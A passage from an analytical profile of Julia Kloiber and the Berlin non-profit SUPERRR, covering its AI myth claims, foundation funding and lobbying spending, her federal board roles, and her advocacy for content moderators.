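SUPERRR has made its broader claims about AI mainly at public events. In 2025 it contributed to events at political education institutions in Saarbrücken and Tutzing. In January 2026 it held three evenings titled "AI: Power, Myths, Misconceptions" at libraries in the Berlin district of Pankow. Kloiber was on the programme for all three. *AI myths and AI slop* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, describes the last evening, where she appeared with Frederike Kaltheuner and the newsletter's author.

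SUPERRR's *AI Myths* begins with the sensible advice to name a particular method, such as a language model or image recognition, because "AI" covers many techniques with different risks. SUPERRR does not always follow this advice. For example, it goes on to say that an AI model trained on historical data reproduces the past by definition. A model can learn old prejudices from old data, which matters if an employer uses it to choose staff, but it can also combine what it has learned into something new, such as a program for a task nobody had set before.

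The evidence for its other claims is uneven. SUPERRR says large models will keep needing a lot of energy and water, and cites technology companies' interest in nuclear power. This interest suggests that total demand is rising, but it doesn't show how much energy each use will need. SUPERRR also says that by 2024 large language models had translated 57 percent of the content on the internet. This is hard to believe, since such models had only been in wide use for a short time and older software had been translating websites for years.

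In SUPERRR's article *AI*, a colleague of Kloiber's cited an MIT Media Lab figure that 95 percent of organisations saw no measurable return on their investment in generative AI. The colleague blamed low-quality AI content and concluded that the companies selling AI lacked a workable business model. The figure covers only returns that buyers could measure, so by itself it supports neither conclusion. It is also a poor guide to what newer systems can do. The article accepts that AI is useful for quick translation, accessibility and some programming.

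An audience member asked about the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. The colleague replied that giving a product a constitution helped create a myth that it was much more than a product. This is mostly an objection to the name and leaves open whether the document's rules are good.

Lindinger's proposals in her interview are more useful to a lawmaker. She wanted companies to disclose training data for audits, and she wanted audits to be compulsory for systems used where discrimination is common. She also wanted people to be able to object to an automated decision, or have an interest group object for them, since those who face discrimination often have less time and money to enforce their rights. These proposals do not depend on AI being overrated, and arguably matter more if it works well enough for many authorities and employers to adopt it.

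### Kloiber's post and the 2025 accounts

Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), SUPERRR's entry in the official register of lobbyists, lists Kloiber and Lindinger as co-managing directors in July 2026. Both were also registered as lobbyists, along with Lisa Ama Schrade. Besides lobbying on digital violence, SUPERRR wanted patients to be able to control their health data without too much effort, and it urged parliament to reject a package of security and asylum laws completely.

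SUPERRR received between €830,001 and €840,000 in donations in 2025. The register gives amounts in ranges and names five foundations.

| Foundation | Donation in 2025 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Luminate | €220,001 to €230,000 | Core funding for work on futures and policy |
| Stiftung Mercator | €130,001 to €140,000 | Core funding to develop civil society foresight |
| Oak Foundation | €120,001 to €130,000 | Support for European organisations working on digital violence |
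| Ford Foundation | €110,001 to €120,000 | Core funding for policy and work on futures |
| Open Society Foundations | €70,001 to €80,000 | Core funding for networks, policy and advocacy |

Together they gave between €650,005 and €700,000, roughly 77 to 84 percent of all donations. SUPERRR also received between €140,001 and €150,000 from the federal environment and consumer protection ministry for its digital fairness project. It had no income from membership fees.

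This makes SUPERRR vulnerable to decisions it cannot control. If Luminate stopped paying, SUPERRR would lose more than a quarter of its donations. Still, four of the five foundations provide core funding, which pays for the organisation and its general work. OKF Germany had complained in 2013 that funders never paid for these. Five large donors are also a wider base than Kloiber had at the Prototype Fund, where she relied on a single ministry.

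Foundation-funded advocacy also raises a question about democracy, because wealthy donors can give some causes more influence than others, and the public cannot vote the donors out. SUPERRR's structure does little to address this, as it has no paying members to whom it must justify its positions, but it does name its large donors publicly and states that it lobbies only on its own behalf. Without foundation money, groups like the Kenyan data labellers would find it harder to reach German politicians, while technology companies can pay for their own lobbyists. SUPERRR opposed the government's security package, so public grants have not kept it from criticising the state. It is harder to tell whether an organisation avoids subjects that its private donors would dislike. Funding and public work do overlap. For example, Stiftung Mercator supported *Inside AI's Human Assembly Line* (Kloiber, Kinyua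 and Kanyugi, 2026), a re:publica session about data work.

SUPERRR spent €60,001 to €70,000 on lobbying in 2025, compared with €20,001 to €30,000 in 2022, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). Its spending at least doubled and may have more than tripled. The 2025 amount was still only about 6 to 7 percent of its donations and federal grant combined, and paid for the equivalent of one full-time post. The only lobbyist registered in the earlier entry was an employee, Corinna Vetter, so Kloiber was registered later.

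Donations are harder to compare. SUPERRR reported no gifts above €20,000 for 2022, although Open Society Foundations supported the feminist policy project that began that year. The foundation may have paid less than that or paid later, or SUPERRR may have recorded the money under another heading. The federal grant, however, grew from between €30,001 and €40,000 in 2022 to about four times as much in 2025.

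## Government boards, conference talks and columns

While SUPERRR was lobbying the government, Kloiber also sat on two federal boards. One was the supervisory board of DigitalService, the state-owned company that builds software for the government, and the other was the advisory board for Germany's Digital Strategy.

### The seat at DigitalService

DigitalService began in 2019 as 4Germany, a non-profit start-up whose fellowships brought technical specialists into ministries for a few months. In autumn 2020 the federal government turned it into a wholly government-owned limited company to develop software in-house. The supervisory board first met in February 2021 and included a member from digital civil society from the start, according to the timeline in DigitalService's *The digitalization partner for public administration*.

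Kloiber was probably that member. When four new people joined the board in December 2022, DigitalService (2022) listed her among the members staying on, as the representative of civil society. The board then had eight members: four from the Chancellery and the ministries for the interior, finance and digital affairs, the chair of the Bundestag's digital committee, a management consultant, a researcher and Kloiber.

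Kloiber was one of eight members of DigitalService's supervisory board. PublicSpaces and Werkleitz both call it an "advisory board", which understates the role. A company can ignore an advisory board's suggestions, whereas a supervisory board oversees the managing directors and, under German company law, can normally inspect the books and demand reports. Kloiber could ask difficult questions, but she could not set the company's course as a single board member, and the government, as the owner of a limited company, could give the managers direct instructions.

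Some of the company's work was close to what she had asked for at OKF Germany. In 2022 it started building a public information system for federal laws and court decisions. A test version opened in April 2025 with a documented programming interface. Supervisory boards discuss company business in confidence, so this similarity is not evidence that she influenced the work.

It is unclear whether Kloiber still sits on DigitalService's supervisory board in 2026. The last dated confirmation is from December 2022, and in November 2026 the company listed its managers on its website but not its supervisory board. Undated biographies are unreliable. For example, the festival Ars Electronica linked her to "Digital Service 4 Germany", a name the company had dropped in May 2022, in a text that must date from late 2022 or later because it mentions the Digital Strategy board.

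### Advising on the Digital Strategy

The federal cabinet adopted the Digital Strategy in late August 2022 as its framework for digital policy until the next election. Later that year the digital and transport minister, Volker Wissing, appointed an advisory board of 19 people from business, research and civil society. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a professor at the University of Bonn, and Thomas Koenen of the Federation of German Industries chaired the board. Members worked unpaid, which is easier for someone from a large business association than for the head of a small non-profit.

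The board was one of three ways to monitor the strategy, according to the BMDV, Wissing's ministry. Ministries would record their progress on all 135 targets in a database. A research group, Agora Digitale Transformation, would work out how to measure whether selected policies made life easier for citizens. The advisory board would focus on the flagship projects, which the government called "lighthouses". Officials were to present two at each of ten meetings a year, and the ministry would publish regular updates on their progress.

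The members divided up the 19 flagship projects, with several members acting as "sponsors" for each. Over ten sessions, the sponsors got to know their projects and gave first feedback. This worked well at the start but was less useful for problems that many projects shared, so in 2024 the organisers sorted the projects into five groups. One group worked on measuring results, and another on continuing a project after its temporary funding ended.

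To get officials to talk openly, the board agreed not to report on individual projects during the 2024 programme. It used the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This probably made the advice better, but the public could not learn from the board which projects were in trouble, even though Wissing had wanted the monitoring to make progress visible to the public.

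### The December 2024 verdict

The board was much blunter about the strategy as a whole. In December 2024 it published its conclusions in DigitalService's *Forderungen und Impulse für eine digitale Zukunft*, which it co-wrote. The members welcomed the government's attempts to measure results, but concluded that the Digital Strategy was a collection of over 140 separate measures rather than a real strategy. Each ministry had proposed its own measures instead of deriving them from common goals. The government had not defined a lighthouse project or given clear criteria for choosing the 19. The board thought Germany needed only one lighthouse, a clear picture of what digitisation was supposed to achieve.

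It recommended a central body with its own digital budget to steer the strategy. Ministries would concentrate on policy and leave software projects to specialist organisations. Each project would state publicly whom it was meant to help and how, choose three or four indicators, and release new figures regularly, perhaps once a year.

By the end of January 2023, people were using DigitalService's BundesIdent app for 19.9 percent of identifications in an online property tax return. That figure measures how often people chose the app over the alternatives, but not whether it saved them time or trouble. The board wanted projects to measure the benefit to the public as well.

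Another of its complaints was that the government usually paid for temporary projects and rarely for permanent operation, so finished services often went unused. The volunteer apps of Code for Germany and the prototypes of the Prototype Fund had the same problem during Kloiber's years at OKF Germany, although a ministry is much better placed to solve it.

In criticising the strategy, the board's members pointed out that the federal audit office had reached similar conclusions in 2024. It is unclear whether a German government could do what the board asked. The constitution makes each minister responsible for their own department, and a central digital budget would take money and power away from other ministries. One would expect such a system to produce a list of separate ministry projects. The board answered that the whole government had to commit to the strategy, but that does not explain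 why a minister would agree to give up control.

DigitalService also had something to gain, because more work for specialist organisations could mean more work for it. Kloiber was on its supervisory board by 2022 and may still have been when the report came out. The advice may well be right, since ministries often lack people with experience of running software projects.

The verdict is the whole board's. The board had 17 members by then, all listed as authors, and the list does not show which passages, if any, Kloiber wrote.

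### After the change of government

In 2025 Friedrich Merz's new government created a separate digital ministry and put Karsten Wildberger, a former head of the electronics retailer Ceconomy, in charge. The ministry partly met the board's demand for a central authority, though there is no sign that the report led to its creation.

According to heise online's *Missing Link*, a review of the ministry's first year, Wildberger ran it as a "state product agency" with measurable targets and firm delivery dates, such as 2 January 2027 for a digital wallet. The reviewer thought Wildberger was much less comfortable with debates about how digitisation should shape society. The board had also wanted measurable targets, but it wanted ministries to make policy and other organisations to build the products.

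According to the European Forum Alpbach, where Kloiber spoke in 2024, she joined the advisory board in 2022. She was still a member in December 2024. The strategy covered only the parliamentary term that ended in 2025, so the board's original task ended then. It is unclear whether the board was formally dissolved, but biographies that still list the role in the present tense are probably out of date.

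The Goethe-Institut and Werkleitz also list Kloiber on the advisory boards of Wikimedia's open science programme, Offene Wissenschaft, and of the Postcode Lottery, a charity lottery in Germany. Neither gives dates for these roles. The PublicSpaces biography mentions the lottery role but not the Wikimedia one, which may have ended by the time it was written. That biography must date from late 2022 or later because it includes the Digital Strategy board.

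### "Exploitation as a Service"

Kloiber's talks and articles are better evidence of her own views than a report written by 17 board members. Her best-documented talk is "Content Moderation: Exploitation as a Service", which she gave with Daniel Motaung at re:publica on 6 June 2023. Motaung lost his job as a moderator in 2019 while filing the papers for a trade union, and has since fought in court for better working conditions. In the talk's summary, Kloiber and Motaung (2023) argued that social media platforms could not exist without moderators, but that moderators worked under exploitative conditions.

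Kloiber had given her reasons that February, when she announced a summit of moderators in Berlin that SUPERRR was hosting with the union ver.di and the campaign group Foxglove. Moderators remove millions of harmful posts, and Kloiber (2023), in *Moderators of the World Unite*, called them "key safety workers" who were underpaid and outsourced, and whose mental health suffered terribly. Outsourcing matters to the argument because the platform profits from the moderators' work while a contractor employs them. If a moderator becomes ill after months of watching violent videos, the platform can treat this as the contractor's problem.

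Kloiber developed the case in *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen* (2024), an article for the journal *WSI-Mitteilungen*. It opens on 1 May 2023 in a Nairobi hotel, where 150 moderators had met to organise. Almost all of them had lost their jobs without notice a few days earlier. One compared the work to sending miners into an unstable shaft without safety equipment. Kloiber also reported that many moderators develop conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

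The article's title means "cleaners of the digital platforms". Kloiber had earlier used the phrase "cleaners of democracy", which Alina Darmstadt and colleagues quoted in an article for a research institute in Jena. They estimated that Germany had at least 5,000 content moderators. Many were well educated and spoke several languages, but depended on the job because of their immigration status.

A platform could reply that moderators take the job voluntarily, and that it may be better than their other options. If higher wages and stricter safety rules made the work more expensive, companies might move it to another country or automate it, and the moderators would lose their income. The point about choice is weak when someone's right to stay in a country depends on the job, or when people do not know beforehand how the work will affect them.

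The risk to jobs is more serious. The TikTok moderators in Berlin lost theirs despite the strike. This does not make the old conditions acceptable, but a campaign for better moderation jobs also needs a plan for people whose jobs disappear.

Automation could help moderators by sparing them the worst material, but so far it has often left that material to them. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, explains that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing. However, the institute cites research from 2019, and AI has since become much better at judging images and text. People may now have to look at far fewer such posts, even if the remaining ones are just as bad.

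Kloiber's evidence also shows the kind of harm moderators suffer more clearly than its extent. People who attend a union meeting days after losing their jobs are not a typical sample of moderators, and the word "many" does not give a rate of illness. A survey across several companies and countries would let researchers compare moderators with people in other stressful jobs.

Kloiber was right that moderators were starting to organise. *Global alliance of content moderators forms to fight exploitative working conditions* (Weatherbed, 2025) reports that they formed a global alliance in April 2025. She returned to the subject at re:publica in 2026.

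### Who can afford to fail

The organisers of re:publica 2023, whose motto was "Cash", interviewed Kloiber about money and innovation. In the interview, *rp23 keynote speaker Julia Kloiber*, she said that "being able to fail means above all being able to afford to fail", in response to the technology industry's frequent praise of failure as a way to learn. A single parent with rent to pay, for example, usually can't spend half a year on an idea that comes to nothing. She therefore wanted wealth redistribution, educational equity and a fairer division of care work to come first. She also recommended three books whose titles refer to time, marriage and money: Teresa Bücker's *Alle Zeit*, Emilia Roig's *Das Ende der Ehe* and Anna Mayr's *Geld spielt keine Rolle*.

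Her experience at the Prototype Fund partly supports this. The first grantees had to cover a large share of the costs themselves, which gave people with savings an advantage. But the funding did not attract many women. Care work may have kept some from applying, as Kloiber's argument suggests. Few women may also have been writing open-source software in the first place, in which case education and the field's culture matter more.

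Kloiber's argument for redistribution is more convincing as a case for fairness than as a prediction of more inventions. She was mainly talking about who gets the chance to try, and a country can produce plenty of successful start-ups while most people never have that chance. Redistribution is arguably a slow and uncertain way to get more innovation. Higher taxes on wealth might discourage the investors who back risky ideas, and a grant reaches a programmer much sooner than a change in the tax system.

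### Talks about the future

Kloiber's website lists a 2018 talk at the Personal Democracy Forum for central and eastern Europe, "Future Perfect – how to speculate about the future and drive change". She also gave a keynote called "Request for Optimism" at the Impakt Festival in Utrecht. Both titles fit the case for positive scenarios that she made in *Ding* in 2019.

Speculation is hard to turn into change because a group can agree on an attractive future and still disagree about who should pay for it or give up power. In their 2023 talk on content moderation, Kloiber and Motaung also promised visions for the field, but the route to change was clearer because they presented those visions alongside a campaign in which workers were already demanding their rights.

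### The columns and her views on AI

Kloiber has also written a monthly column for *MIT Technology Review* in Germany. Its subjects include car subscriptions, the privacy of period-tracking apps under US abortion bans and the Deutschlandticket, a flat-rate ticket for local public transport. "Content-Moderatoren, vereinigt euch" ("Content moderators, unite") took up the same cause as her re:publica talk.

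Two other headlines could mislead readers about her position on AI risk. "Die KI-Illusion" ("The AI illusion") could refer to an exaggerated idea of what AI can do, or to the impression that a machine is doing work that people do behind the scenes. "Sagt die Apokalypse ab" ("Cancel the apocalypse") has a subtitle about the need for new visions of the digital future, and does not mention AI. A person can want more hopeful visions and still believe that AI could cause a disaster. Editors also often write the headlines, so the wording may not be hers.

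Kloiber's clearest public statements related to AI are about labour, such as her remarks on data workers to the Bundestag's digital committee in April 2026. She was concerned there with harm already happening to identifiable people. Someone with that concern could hold almost any view of what more powerful AI might do later, so her opinion on catastrophic risk is unclear.
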